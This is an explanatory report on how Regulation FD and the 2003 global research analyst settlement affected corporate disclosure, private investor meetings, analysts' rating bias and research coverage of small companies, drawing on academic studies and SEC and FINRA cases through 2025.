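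Public announcements multiplied. One wire service carried 11,000 company webcasts between October 2000 and late April 2001, up from 3,000 in the same months a year earlier. It also carried more than ten times as many announcements of earnings guidance as in the earlier period. But a company that broke news on a webcast usually also had to issue a press release to satisfy stock-exchange rules. It often issued one release to announce the webcast, another with the news and a third in case a manager had accidentally disclosed something. One company put out "no new news" releases to confirm that its earlier forecast still stood. The increase in announcements therefore overstates how much more investors learned.

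*The Effect of Regulation FD on Management Earnings Forecasts* (Heflin, Kross and Suk, 2015) found that after the rule, managers increasingly used public forecasts to lower expectations. For example, a company that expects to earn $0.97 a share when analysts expect $1.00 can forecast $0.95, so that analysts cut their estimates and its results beat them. This happened more when analysts had been optimistic and at companies that had practiced selective disclosure before the rule, which suggests that managers were now doing in public what they had once done in private calls. These downward forecasts also became less accurate and less informative. Part of the growth in disclosure that the early studies welcomed was therefore an attempt to manage expectations.

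Caution also seems to have slowed companies' use of new technology. In 2000 the SEC said that a company could not comply by posting news only on its own website, though it expected that to change as more people went online. In *The Chilling Effect of Regulation FD* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019), James Naughton, Mohamed Al Guindy and Ryan Riordan used Twitter to study whether companies hesitate to adopt a new channel until the SEC has clearly approved it for disclosure. Twitter suits the question because companies never had to use it, and earlier research had found that they benefited in the stock market when they did. If they still stayed away, something was probably deterring them. The researchers regard the result as evidence of a chilling effect, but it concerns only the choice of channel, and a company that avoided Twitter may still have put the same news in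 a press release.

### Small and high-technology companies

Koch, Lefanowicz and Robinson (2013) reviewed the academic literature on the rule in *Regulation FD*. They concluded that it had eliminated the advantage of favored investors and analysts, that some companies had responded by publishing more, and that investors in the average company were no worse informed. Campbell and colleagues' evidence of trading before filings makes "eliminated" too strong, but for most companies the main predictions of the rule's critics did not come true. The exceptions were small companies and high-technology companies, for which the reviewers found that the total amount of information in the market had fallen.

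One reason is probably that small companies' public disclosures reach fewer people. A lawyer at the SEC's roundtable described clients who issued press releases that no wire service would carry. Before the rule, such a company could phone the one or two analysts who followed it, and they would tell their clients. Technology companies have a different problem, because much of their value depends on products they have not yet launched. Managers who might have discussed those products with a trusted analyst will not discuss them in front of competitors.

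The technology crash also hit small companies hardest, so it may have caused some of the damage that researchers blame on Regulation FD. *A Re-examination of Information Flow in Financial Markets* finds that the extra volatility at small companies was temporary. But Knowledge at Wharton's *How Enhanced Stock Disclosure Rules Have Raised Costs for Small Firms* describes a paper by Wharton researchers that raised serious questions about the rule's costs. A small company's share price can also become less volatile while investors still know less about the company than they used to.

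Eleswarapu and colleagues found that trading costs fell most for smaller and less traded shares, which is compatible with the review despite the apparent contradiction. If a company stops talking to anyone, no customer has an information advantage over the dealer, so the extra amount the dealer charges to cover that risk falls even though nobody has learned anything. At some small companies, the rule probably made investors more equal partly by leaving the best-informed ones with less information.

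## What records of private meetings show

Regulation FD lets managers meet investors in private but bars them from disclosing anything material when they do. *What Do Investors Ask Managers Privately?* (Park and Soltes, 2017) cites a survey of investor-relations officers in which 70 percent of companies gave investors private access to senior executives. Another survey found an average of 114 one-on-one meetings per company in 2015. The veteran fund managers and analysts surveyed for IR Impact's *How IROs can navigate potentially perilous private meetings* (2023) averaged 23 such meetings a quarter. Researchers have obtained meeting logs, tracked company jets and collected leaked schedules to find out what investors gain from these meetings. Most found that investors with access trade better for a while, but hardly any of the evidence proves that a manager broke the rule.

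### The mosaic

Regulation FD lets managers supply immaterial facts that an investor can piece together into a material "mosaic", and this has become the standard defense of private meetings. *Corporate Jets and Private Meetings with Investors* (Bushee, Gerakos and Lee, 2012) gives an example from an invitation-only conference in 2007. When asked why tuna supplies were low, the finance chief of the food company Del Monte replied that the fish had been swimming below the reach of the nets and that the problem should pass within two months. Most listeners could not have said whether this was good or bad news, but an investor who had already estimated Del Monte's tuna profits could revise the estimate. The violation would have been much clearer if the finance chief had added that profit margins would drop by 5 percent.

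Investors also watch how managers behave. Adam Grossman, an analyst at a Boston investment firm, told Fortune (2016) that an executive who tenses up or glances at the finance chief reveals something. "It's not a violation," he said of reading such signs, "but it's an advantage." *The Benefits of Access* (2024), which studied investors' meetings with companies whose shares they own, found that the meetings conveyed soft information rather than hard figures. The fund managers still traded profitably around the meetings, and traded more when the tone was very positive or very negative.

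### What investors ask

Park and Soltes came closest to observing the conversations directly. In 2015 and 2016 they placed a research associate in the private meetings of two companies to write down investors' questions. Managers introduced the associate as someone helping them run better meetings. At one of the companies, a biotechnology firm worth nearly $1 billion, investors asked 949 questions in 66 meetings and calls.

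| What the investor wanted | Example | Share of questions | Meetings with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| More detail on public news | "Was the product manufactured from the same lot as for the trials?" | 77% | 98% |
| A reaction to the investor's own idea | "What stops another company from buying you?" | 9% | 67% |
| Newer figures than the published ones | "How much cash do you have now?" | 6% | 59% |
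| Facts that anyone could look up | "Who are your largest shareholders?" | 4% | 38% |
| A sense of the managers' thinking | "What keeps you up at night?" | 4% | 33% |

Requests for newer figures carry the most legal risk. One investor asked whether the company's second-quarter expectations were still valid. The SEC had warned in 2000 that answering that kind of question privately probably breaks the rule. One in four requests for newer figures came in the three weeks before an earnings release. Nobody made such a request on the public conference calls of the other company, a defense contractor.

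The rule holds managers responsible for what they disclose, so investors may ask anything. Park and Soltes agreed not to record the managers' replies, to protect them from regulators, so it is unknown whether they answered. Both companies let an observer in, so they probably had less to hide than most.

### How much the investors gain

Solomon and Soltes (2015), in *What Are We Meeting For?*, studied one company's complete log of its private meetings. The company, a medium-sized firm listed on the New York Stock Exchange, held 935 one-on-one meetings with 340 institutional investors between November 2004 and March 2010. They compared the log with the shareholdings that large investors must report every quarter. When investors who had met managers increased their holdings by one standard deviation more than average, the share price rose 4.2 percent more in the following month. Investors' trades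 in quarters when they had no meeting did not predict returns.

An edge of 4.2 percent in a month is too large to take literally. It rests on 57 months of one company's share price, and the difference between trades by investors who had meetings and trades by other investors was not statistically significant. Quarterly reports also do not show whether an investor traded before or after a meeting, although the result held for meetings early in the quarter.

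The log contains little evidence of lawbreaking. Hedge funds gained from the meetings, but pension funds, banks and investment advisers did not. If managers had been disclosing next quarter's profits, nearly all of these investors could have used the figure. Managers also had little reason to favor hedge funds, since they wanted long-term shareholders. It is more likely that hedge funds asked better questions or made better use of the answers.

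*Do Investors Benefit from Selective Access to Management?* (Bushee, Jung and Miller, 2013) examined 7,668 company presentations at conferences from 2003 to 2008. The public could usually follow the presentation online, but about half the conferences also scheduled private sessions for invited investors. Some offered one-on-one meetings all day, and others a small-group session right after the presentation. Trades became larger both before and after the presentation at conferences with one-on-one meetings, but only afterward at those with a small-group session. A delayed reaction to the presentation would not explain the earlier increase, which occurred only where managers were already meeting investors.

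Investors who traded in the same direction as the market during the one-on-one hours would have gained about 0.30 percent three to six days after the presentation, or $30,000 on a $10 million position. The gain disappeared soon afterward. The calculation covers everyone trading in those hours, so the people in the meetings may have earned more. Managers may have let material information slip, but investors could also have gained this much by piecing together immaterial details and reading body language.

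Roadshows, on which managers visit investors in their offices, are harder to observe because companies rarely announce them. Bushee, Gerakos and Lee searched for them in almost 400,000 flights by the jets of 396 companies from 2007 to 2010, counting trips to several financial centers within three days as probable roadshows. Share prices moved slightly more during these trips than during others. The difference was 3.7 percent of the usual movement, which would turn a typical 2 percent change into about 2.07 percent. In the published version, Bushee, Gerakos and Lee (2018) found trading gains only at companies with complex information that held few private meetings. Executives also fly to New York to see bankers and lawyers, so flights are only a rough guide to who met whom.

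*Non-Deal Roadshows, Informed Trading, and Analyst Conflicts of Interest* (Bradley, Jame and Williams, 2021) used better data and found a larger trading advantage. A financial news service had collected the dates and cities of more than 40,000 roadshows from 2013 to 2019, partly through leaks from brokerage staff. Institutions based near a city on the route traded 85 percent more of the visiting company's shares that quarter. The shares they bought most heavily beat the ones they sold most heavily by 1.43 percent over the next quarter, more than six times the gap for institutions elsewhere. Small investors traded worse than usual in the weeks after a roadshow but not after a conference. Conference dates are public, so small investors can at least tell when others may know more.

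These studies measure who profited, not what managers disclosed. *Trading Prior to the Disclosure of Material Information* (Campbell, Twedt and Whipple, 2021) comes closer to evidence of a breach because it examines trading before Regulation FD filings, in which the company itself treats the news as material. It reports abnormal trading volume of 21 percent in the hour before a filing and 13 percent in the day before. This extra trading was concentrated at small companies with weak outside monitoring, and in cases where the news concerned an important contract or the company was holding investor conferences.

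Even so, early trading does not necessarily mean the company broke Regulation FD. If a manager reveals something by accident, the company generally has 24 hours to publish it, and investors can trade in the meantime. The other party to a contract may also leak the news. Executives who trade on the news themselves break insider trading law rather than Regulation FD.

### The Siebel defeat

The SEC settled its first six Regulation FD cases for minor penalties. The seventh was the first to go before a judge, and the SEC lost. In 2003 the finance chief of Siebel Systems, a software company, told investors privately that business activity was good and that potential sales were growing. The SEC argued that this was more optimistic than the company's public statements. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2005, ruling that managers need not "only utter verbatim statements that were previously publicly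 made" and that a move in the share price is not enough by itself to prove that information was material.

After the ruling, the risk of punishment fell but the rule's text stayed the same, which gave researchers an unusual chance to study the effect of enforcement. *Did the Siebel Systems Case Limit the SEC's Ability to Enforce Regulation Fair Disclosure?* (Allee, 2019) describes research by Allee and three co-authors on investment institutions that trade often. From 1995 to 1999, these institutions sold unusually heavily in the quarter before a company's earnings dropped sharply, as if they knew what was coming. This pattern disappeared from 2001 to 2004, after Regulation FD took effect, and returned from late 2005 to 2009.

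That last period includes the financial crisis, when funds had many other reasons to sell. But the selling returned only at companies that had closed their conference calls to the public before Regulation FD. It also returned only at companies that attended investor conferences, and only among institutions with large stakes. If legal mosaic conversations at conferences were the whole explanation, the same companies should have shown early selling between 2001 and 2004, but they did not.

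Analysts seem to have benefited too. *The Effect of Corporate Disclosure Regulation on Managers' Private Communications* (Ali, Durney and colleagues, 2022) compared the year before the ruling with the year after. After the ruling, share prices moved an extra 0.09 percentage points on days when analysts published, about an eighth of the movement that companies' own announcements caused. The increase was larger when an analyst's report mentioned a recent meeting with managers. Foreign companies exempt from the rule showed no significant increase.

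Some of the new information was probably material, because the increase was larger in the two days before a company's Regulation FD filing. Some was probably legal to share, because analysts who had just started following a company gained less, as expected if they had few pieces of the mosaic to work with. According to the published version, *Managers' Private Communications with Analysts*, the effect faded once the SEC resumed enforcement in 2009. Regulation FD therefore seems to have worked best when managers thought the SEC could win.

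### AT&T and later cases

The SEC had more success in two cases where analysts cut their forecasts after private calls from a company. In June 2007 managers at the retailer Office Depot phoned analysts to warn that the weak economy was hurting sales. Analysts cut their forecasts, and days later the company gave a similar warning in a public filing. Office Depot said it had disclosed nothing material in the calls, but it paid a penalty to settle the case.

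In 2021 the SEC sued AT&T and three of its investor-relations staff on similar grounds. It alleged that in early 2016 AT&T learned that weak smartphone sales would leave its revenue below analysts' forecasts. According to the SEC, the three then phoned analysts at about 20 firms and gave them internal sales figures, until the average forecast was low enough for AT&T to beat. AT&T denied that the figures were material. Debevoise's *Insider Trading & Disclosure Update* (2022) reported that the judge refused that year to decide the case for either side without a trial. In December 2022 AT&T settled for $6.25 million and the three employees for $25,000 each, without admitting wrongdoing. AT&T's penalty was the largest in a Regulation FD case, but its revenue in the quarter concerned was about $40 billion.

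Regulation FD cases have remained scarce. Bradley and colleagues cite a count of 13 from the rule's adoption to 2019. Holland & Knight's *3 French Hens?* (2024) reports that the SEC brought or settled 35 insider-trading actions in the 2024 financial year, and calls that year's Regulation FD settlement "rare". In September 2024 the betting company DraftKings agreed to pay $200,000 over posts about its growth on its chief executive's personal social media accounts. Anyone could read the posts, so the SEC did not have to prove what someone had said in private.

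### Why private conduct is hard to police

Usually nobody keeps a record of a private meeting that the SEC could check. Investor-relations officers told Solomon and Soltes that many companies keep no electronic archive of their meetings because they fear liability. In the Office Depot and AT&T cases, the SEC could compare the dates of analysts' published forecasts with phone records. A hedge fund that hears the same information publishes no forecast and reports its shareholdings only once a quarter.

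Investors who attend these meetings also have little reason to report a leak, since they would lose access to the managers and might have to admit to trading on inside information. Managers face more legal risk when they speak publicly. Ali and colleagues point out that shareholders can bring a class action over a published forecast that turns out too optimistic, but that a private remark is very unlikely to lead to one. A manager who wants to sound hopeful is therefore safer doing so in private, which is the opposite of what Regulation FD was meant to encourage.

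Some critics want to go further than the present rule. *Selective Disclosure* (2024), a post on a website for corporate lawyers, reports an argument that banning private investor meetings may be the only workable solution. It also mentions stricter professional standards for investor-relations staff. A ban would be simple to state, but it would also end legal conversations, and managers could still phone investors they knew. Solomon and Soltes suggest publishing transcripts instead, as companies do for earnings calls. Investors would probably ask less, because their questions would reveal their ideas to competitors.

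Publishing only the date of each meeting and the names of the investors would cost less. The Shenzhen Stock Exchange in China already requires companies to report site visits. Bradley and colleagues think disclosing roadshows might reduce the harm to small investors, who could wait a few weeks before trading. A list would not reveal what managers said, but the SEC could compare it with trading records to decide which meetings to investigate.

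## Analysts' ratings at the banks that settled and at their rivals

Analysts who depend on a company's managers for private meetings have a reason to write favorably about it. In the 1990s, analysts at investment banks had a second reason, because their employers earned fees from many of the companies they rated. To address this conflict, the securities industry's own regulators wrote rules for every brokerage in 2002, and twelve banks accepted stricter terms in the analyst settlement in 2003 and 2004. Ratings became much less flattering. The banks that settled also gradually stopped favoring their own clients, while their rivals continued to do so, which suggests that the settlement did more than the general rules. A court ended what remained of the settlement in December 2025.

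### Thirty-five buys for every sell

In the late 1990s, analysts almost never told investors to sell. *Buys, holds, and sells* (Barber, Lehavy and colleagues, 2006) covers ratings from January 1996 to June 2003. The data included 438,000 recommendations from 463 banks and brokerages on more than 12,000 companies, according to the University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (2004).

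| Date | Buy | Sell |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, around 2000 | 74% | 2% |
| Middle of 2002 | 60% | 5% |
| End of 2002 | 45% | 14% |
| June 2003 | 42% | 17% |

Banking fees cannot fully explain why analysts gave so many buy ratings, because brokerages that regulators never accused also gave out far more buys than sells. Share prices were rising, and a buy rating tends to bring in more trading commissions than a sell, since any investor can act on a buy but usually only people who own the shares can act on a sell.

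A fairer test compares ratings of the same company by analysts whose employers did and did not do business with it. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that before the reforms, analysts were more likely to rate a company a buy if their own brokerage had recently sold its securities. *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) found that this bias was strongest during the bubble of the late 1990s, but that share prices reacted as if investors discounted the opinions of conflicted analysts.

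Some investors may have lost money anyway. GAO's *Securities Research* (2012) cites a study that found wealth moved from individuals to institutions during the periods when analysts at the settling banks had allegedly misled investors. This is in tension with Agrawal and Chen's finding, because investors should not lose much by trading at prices that already allow for the bias. But Agrawal and Chen measured an average over many ratings, while the other study looked at the worst episodes.

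### Two sets of rules at once

The general rules came before the settlement. The New York Stock Exchange and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which both regulated their own members, proposed them in February 2002, and the SEC approved them that May. Under the NASD's version, Rule 2711, bankers could no longer supervise analysts or approve their reports. Brokerages could not promise favorable research to win business or pay an analyst for a particular deal. Every report had to show what percentage of the brokerage's ratings were buys, holds and sells. The two bodies added more restrictions in 2003, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required, and again in 2005. In 2007 they merged their enforcement staff into the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which still regulates brokerages.

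The settlement covered much of the same ground but went further in several places, as GAO's comparison shows.

| Subject | General rules, for every brokerage | Settlement, for twelve banks |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts joining pitches for banking business | Banned from 2003 | Banned |
| Analysts' pay | No payment for a specific deal | No link to banking revenue |
| Offices | No equivalent rule | Research and banking physically apart |
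| Which companies analysts cover | No equivalent rule | Bankers have no say |
| Research budget | No equivalent rule | Bankers have no say |
| Bankers asking analysts about a deal | No chaperone required | Only through research managers or with a lawyer or compliance officer present |
| Analysts trading for themselves | Restricted | No equivalent term |

The two reforms came within about a year of each other, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. Comparing the settling banks with other banks can help, because the general rules, the stock-market crash and the bad publicity affected both groups. Any extra fall in bias at the settling banks is the estimated effect of the settlement.

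That estimate combines the effects of everything that happened only to the settling banks, including the fines, published emails and lawsuits, so it cannot show which of them mattered. It may also be too low. SEC staff told GAO that some other brokerages had chosen to follow the settlement's terms, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

### Fewer flattering ratings

GAO reviewed ten studies of the reforms. Five of the six that looked at whether ratings became less optimistic found that they did. The sixth did not adjust for differences between analysts. GAO thought the research could not show which reform had caused the improvement.

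The timing suggests that the general rules did more than the settlement to change ratings. Barber and colleagues found the sharpest shift in the second half of 2002, before the settlement, when brokerages first had to publish their mix of ratings. A bank that has to print "74 percent buy, 2 percent sell" on every report has a good reason to change its ratings. The mix is also useful to investors, because buy ratings from the brokerages that issued the fewest of them outperformed those from the most generous brokerages by half a percentage point a month. But falling share prices and the New York attorney general's release of Merrill Lynch's emails in April 2002 may have contributed to the shift. Ratings fell faster at the banks that later settled than elsewhere, although the same disclosure rule applied to everyone.

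Some of the change came from new labels. Kadan and colleagues found that many brokerages replaced a five-step scale, from strong buy to strong sell, with a three-step one. An analyst who once rated a share a mild buy might now have to call it neutral without having changed their opinion. They also found that buy ratings became rarer and more informative, while ratings as a whole became less informative. This is roughly what one would expect, because when three-quarters of ratings are buys, investors learn little from a new buy and a lot from a downgrade. A more even mix makes buys more informative and downgrades less so.

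Kadan and colleagues found that, after the reforms, analysts whose banks did business with a company were no longer much more likely than other analysts to rate it a buy. But they were still less willing to rate it a hold or sell. The data end in December 2004, only about a year after the court approved the first ten banks' settlement terms.

In *Conflict-of-Interest Reforms and Investment Bank Analysts' Research Biases*, Guan, Lu and Wong (2011) compared analysts' ratings from 1998–2001 with those from 2004–2007. They scored each rating by taking the percentage of other analysts who were less favorable about the same company and subtracting the percentage who were more favorable. If four of ten other analysts are less favorable and two are more favorable, the score is 20.

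At the ten banks that settled first, the average score fell from −1.5 to −7.1. At other investment banks it rose from 0.2 to 3.9, and at independent research firms from 3.0 to 5.9. After adjusting for differences among analysts and among the companies they followed, the settling banks' score fell by almost ten points relative to the research firms' score. No other type of firm's score changed significantly relative to theirs.

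This does not prove that the general rules failed. The score ranks analysts against one another, so if every analyst in the country became equally less optimistic, no score would change. The comparison also rests on only 95 yearly observations of research-firm analysts before the reforms, against 1,011 from the settling banks. Before the reforms, the settling banks' ratings were no more optimistic than the research firms', which counts against the view that banking fees had inflated them across the board. But the score averages all the companies an analyst followed, so it could hide favoritism toward a few clients.

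### Whether banks stopped favoring clients

Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017), in *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias*, looked for that favoritism directly, using data from 1998 to 2009. They compared each rating with the median rating for the same company, then checked whether analysts were more generous when their bank had sold the company's shares or bonds or advised it on a merger. Earlier researchers had mostly counted only share sales.

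Before the settlement, analysts at both groups of banks favored clients. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) found that afterward this bias fell by as much as 81 percent at the twelve settling banks and had disappeared by the end of the study period. It stayed strong at large banks outside the settlement, where analysts gave clients more positive ratings and fewer negative ones. The result did not depend on the switch to three-step rating scales.

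At the banks that settled, the remaining bias toward clients came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement, and their replacements showed none. At other banks, both old and new analysts favored clients. Larocque and her co-authors infer that the settling banks changed their culture, hiring or training. A falling market cannot easily explain why new recruits behaved differently at the two groups of banks.

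The best evidence on the other side comes from Chih-Ying Chen and Peter Chen, whose research HKUST (2010) summarizes. They found that after Rule 2711, analysts' ratings followed estimates of the shares' value more closely and depended less on signs of a conflict of interest, such as how much banking business the analyst's employer did. They credit the rule for the change. However, they studied sell-side analysts as a whole from 1994 to 2005, so improvement at the settling banks alone might have produced that result.

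Enforcement records are consistent with the findings of Corwin and colleagues, though the number of cases is tiny. GAO reports that FINRA punished ten brokerages over conflicts between research and banking from 2005 to 2010. The five cases against settling banks were mostly about missing disclosures. Of the five against other brokerages, three concerned bankers who had influenced analysts' pay, which is much closer to the original offense. FINRA and the SEC presented the small number of cases as a sign that the reforms worked, but it could also mean that some violations went undetected.

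On this evidence, the general rules probably helped end the very high ratio of buy to sell ratings, and the settlement was mostly responsible for stopping banks from favoring their clients. The settlement met its central aim, at least in published ratings until 2009.

### Less biased, but not more useful

The SEC also hoped that investors could judge analysts by their records and get better advice. The evidence that this happened is much weaker. Guan and colleagues found that buy ratings from the settling banks became less profitable to follow. Earnings forecasts by investment banks became less accurate, and those by the settling banks were as optimistic as before. GAO reviewed three studies on whether ratings became more profitable and four on whether investors found them more informative, and only one in each group found an improvement.

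Guan and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lost accuracy. Analysts who worked on deals had learned a lot about the companies involved, research departments had lost their funding from banking fees, and some of the best analysts may have left for better-paid jobs. Regulation FD may also have contributed. It took effect near the end of their "before" period and cut off private news that well-connected analysts at large banks had probably used more than others. In that case, a different reform caused some of the lost accuracy.

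Analysts also found new ways to signal enthusiasm, and many now name a few "top picks" among the shares they rate a buy. Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* describes a study of 3,563 top picks by 113 brokerages from 1999 to 2016. Companies named as top picks were more likely to be banking clients than those with ordinary buy ratings, as a critic would predict, but they were also better investments. The link with banking may exist simply because banks win business from good companies.

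### The 2010 changes and the Toys "R" Us pitches

The settlement let the banks ask the court to change its terms after five years, and the SEC had promised to agree unless it thought a change would harm the public interest. In August 2009 the banks asked to drop the terms that resembled the general rules. On 15 March 2010 Judge William Pauley approved all but one of the requests. He refused to let bankers and analysts discuss market trends without a chaperone, because this would undermine the separation between them. The order removed the settlement's own bans on analysts joining pitches and on tying their pay to banking revenue, but kept the separate offices, the chaperones and the limits on bankers' influence over budgets and coverage.

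Seven weeks later, analysts from seven of the settling banks took part in pitches to the retailer Toys "R" Us and its owners, who had invited ten firms to compete for a role in selling the company's shares to the public. On 5 May the owners had each firm's analyst present separately, to check that the analyst's view of the company's value matched the bankers'. FINRA found that all ten firms had used their analysts to solicit business and had offered favorable coverage, openly or by implication. In December 2014 it fined them a total of $43.5 million. The firms neither admitted nor denied the charges.

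*Misbehaving Bankers* (2015), a law review article, quotes some of the emails. An analyst at Needham, which had not been part of the settlement, wrote, "My whole life is about posturing for the Toys R Us IPO." An analyst at Citigroup, which had been part of it, told a supervisor how much she wanted the bank to win the deal.

Deleting the ban cannot have mattered much legally, since Rule 2711 banned the same conduct. Some lawyers and advisers said they had thought such meetings were allowed in certain circumstances. That is a more plausible excuse for holding a meeting than for promising good coverage at it. The case shows that analysts at banks whose bias had apparently vanished by 2009 were helping to win business again within a year. It does not show that anyone published a slanted rating, because Toys "R" Us abandoned the share sale in 2013.

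The penalties had shrunk too. Citigroup paid $5 million in the Toys "R" Us case, compared with the $400 million its Salomon Smith Barney unit had paid in 2003, though that settlement covered far more misconduct. In 2014 Kara Stein, an SEC commissioner, said FINRA's fines were too often "financially insignificant for the wrongdoers". If the 2003 settlement worked mainly because it made bias expensive, as Corwin and colleagues argue, fines this small would not sustain its effect.

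### How the settlement ended

In its 2012 report, GAO objected that investors got different protection depending on which bank wrote the research, and recommended that the SEC formally assess whether to extend the settlement's remaining terms to every brokerage. SEC staff thought the terms could benefit all investors. FINRA replied that some were costly and would be unfair to firms that nobody had accused, especially small ones. In 2015, FINRA replaced Rule 2711 with Rule 2241, which requires barriers between bankers and analysts but lets each firm decide whether to use chaperones.

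The banks then filed motions in June and December 2025 to end the remaining terms, arguing that they no longer needed separate rules. The SEC consented on 5 December, and Judge Jennifer Rochon granted the request on 16 December, according to NYU's *SEC v. Morgan Stanley & Co. Incorporated* (2025).

Supporters of the decision made several arguments:

- **Harmless contact.** The law firm Ropes & Gray reports the banks' complaint that a banker could not even ask an analyst for the dial-in details of a public call, or listen silently while the analyst spoke to a company's managers.
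- **No public consultation.** SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda (2025), in *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement*, pointed out that the terms came from a court case and never went through public comment. He also blamed them for a decline in research on smaller companies.
- **Wider coverage.** Robert Cook, in *Time to Move On*, wrote as FINRA's chief executive that Rule 2241 binds more than 250 other firms and goes further in some respects, since it covers conflicts unrelated to banking.
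- **No cases.** Cook added that regulators had never brought a case under the settlement, and that it had not prevented the Toys "R" Us pitches.

Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC when it adopted Regulation FD, objected in the *Wall Street Journal* that month. According to Cook's reply, Levitt thought the general rules were inadequate and worried most about losing the chaperones. The law firm Simpson Thacher expected the practical effect to be limited because Rule 2241 covers most of the same ground (*SEC Agrees to Terminate Remaining Undertakings Under the Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025).

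The case for ending the settlement is strong on fairness and on petty restrictions, but weaker on whether the general rules are enough. There may have been no cases under the settlement because the banks obeyed it. The Toys "R" Us pitches broke the general rules as well, so they are evidence against both. The only evidence that separates the effects of the two reforms well shows that the general rules left analysts' bias toward clients intact at other banks. That evidence covers Rule 2711 and stops in 2009, so Rule 2241 may do better. Regulators could also have treated all banks alike by extending the chaperone rule to everyone, at some cost to small firms.

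If the settling banks changed because they feared punishment and hired different people, their new habits may outlast the rules. If they changed because of the chaperones, bias should start to return at those banks, and researchers can look for it by repeating Corwin and colleagues' comparison with ratings from 2026 onward.

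## How many companies analysts follow

Less flattering ratings help only investors in companies that analysts still follow, and many small companies have no analyst. Mark Uyeda, the SEC commissioner who welcomed the end of the analyst settlement, said in December 2025 that it was "not a coincidence" that Wall Street had published much less research since 2004, especially on small and medium-sized companies, according to the legal blog freewritings.law. But by June 2003, four months before a judge approved the settlement, the number of companies with Wall Street coverage had already fallen 25 percent since 1999, according to a Los Angeles Times figure in IR Impact's *Wall Street under reconstruction* (2003). Regulation FD and the settlement probably led analysts to drop some small companies, but so did the stock-market crash and falling income from trading.

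### Who pays for research

Since the 1970s, fund managers have commonly paid for research through the commissions on their trades and passed the cost on to their clients, as Haig explains in *An early assessment of the informational environment for equity investors*. Investors rarely buy individual reports, so a brokerage earns more from following a company whose shares trade heavily, although a small company may take just as much work.

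Suppose a brokerage spends $60,000 a year to follow one company and earns three cents on each share of it that clients trade. To cover the cost, the brokerage needs its clients to trade 2 million shares a year. That is 0.1 percent of the trading in a large company with 2 billion shares traded a year, but 20 percent in a small company with 10 million, and few brokerages can count on that much. If the commission drops to two cents, the brokerage needs 0.15 percent of the trading in the large company and 30 percent in the small one, so the small company is more likely to lose its analyst.

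Banking fees used to fill the gap. A bank that sold $50 million of shares for a newly listed company, at a typical fee of 7 percent, earned $3.5 million, enough to pay for 58 years of research at the cost assumed above. The settlement weakened this link at twelve banks by barring bankers from setting research budgets or choosing which companies analysts followed. Banks can still subsidize research from their other business without breaking the rules, as Haig notes, so IR Impact's *Analyst settlements and bad banking behavior* (2014) overstates the effect when it says the settlement killed the business model behind much stock research. But a research department that has to defend its own budget has good reason to drop companies whose shares seldom trade.

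### Small companies after Regulation FD

Before October 2000, a small company that brought a brokerage little trading could still offer an analyst private news to pass on to clients. Regulation FD removed that reason to follow small companies. *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, information, and the cost of capital* (Gomes, Gorton and Madureira, 2007) found that the rule caused analysts to shift their attention, which hurt small companies by raising their cost of capital, the yearly return investors demand for holding their shares. Public channels did not make up for the loss of the private one. The small companies in the study had an average market value of $71 million, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

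Even a modest rise in the cost of capital matters to a company of that size. If investors value a steady $7.1 million of yearly profit at $71 million, they are asking for a 10 percent return. If they asked for 11 percent, the same company would be worth about $64.5 million, and it would have to give up more of its shares to raise the same amount of money. (These figures illustrate how the loss arises and are not the study's estimate.)

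The rule is hard to blame for all of this, because it took effect in the middle of the technology crash. Brokerages that are cutting staff drop the companies that earn them least, so analysts might have left small companies for large ones in those years without any new rule. Comparing small companies with large ones does not solve this problem, since the cuts would have fallen mainly on the small ones. The finding does fit the wider research on Regulation FD, in which small companies were one of the two groups about which the market ended up with less information.

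### Layoffs and departing stars

Brokerages were closing research departments before anyone signed the analyst settlement. In July 2002 FleetBoston shut its Robertson Stephens unit, which was not one of the twelve banks that settled, and nearly 600 companies lost an analyst. In May 2003, a month after the first ten banks settled, Citigroup, which was one of them, dropped eight of the 43 sectors it covered. The timing suggests that the settlement contributed to Citigroup's decision, but share prices had been falling for three years and banks were earning much less from selling new shares, so Citigroup would have had reason to save money anyway.

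Analysts also left because the settlement cut their pay. A Wharton School dissertation, *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures And Their Impact* (2015), followed the "all-stars", analysts whom investors had ranked among the best in their industries in a yearly magazine poll. Many left the sell side once banks could no longer tie their pay to banking revenue. The dissertation compared banks' industry teams that had lost a star with those that had not. The teams that had lost one then won a smaller share of the business of selling companies' stock, with the largest drop in first-time offerings. The losses were larger where the departing stars had been better.

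Regulators intended part of that loss, since it confirms that star analysts had been bringing in banking business. But the dissertation also found that companies selling shares got poorer coverage and paid more for capital, which nobody intended. Some banks may already have been retreating from an industry when their star analyst left. If so, the departure was a result of the decline as well as a cause.

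### The independent research that few customers read

The settlement set aside $460 million over five years for independent research to replace some of the banks' own. BNY Jaywalk, a distributor that sold many firms' research on one platform, benefited early. Four of the first ten banks to settle had chosen it by the time WatersTechnology published *Independence Day*.

Few customers seem to have looked at the reports. Crossing Wall Street's blog post *The $74 Million Research That No One Wants* describes the first accounts by the consultants who oversaw the program. The ten banks had spent nearly $74 million by mid-2005, about a sixth of the total. At Lehman Brothers, independent research drew less than 1 percent of visits to the bank's website, and its consultant wrote that individual investors used the research less than expected. Lehman served mainly large institutions, which may partly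 explain the low use, but the consultant's remark was about individual investors, the people the program was meant to help.

The research was not more accurate either. Haig reports that Buslepp and colleagues (2014) found that analysts at the independent firms that received settlement money made less accurate earnings forecasts, even though those firms had more to spend. Jacob and Rock (2008) had already found that analysts at investment banks forecast earnings better than independent ones, which Haig attributes to the banks' greater resources. If money were the whole explanation, the settlement payments should have narrowed the gap.

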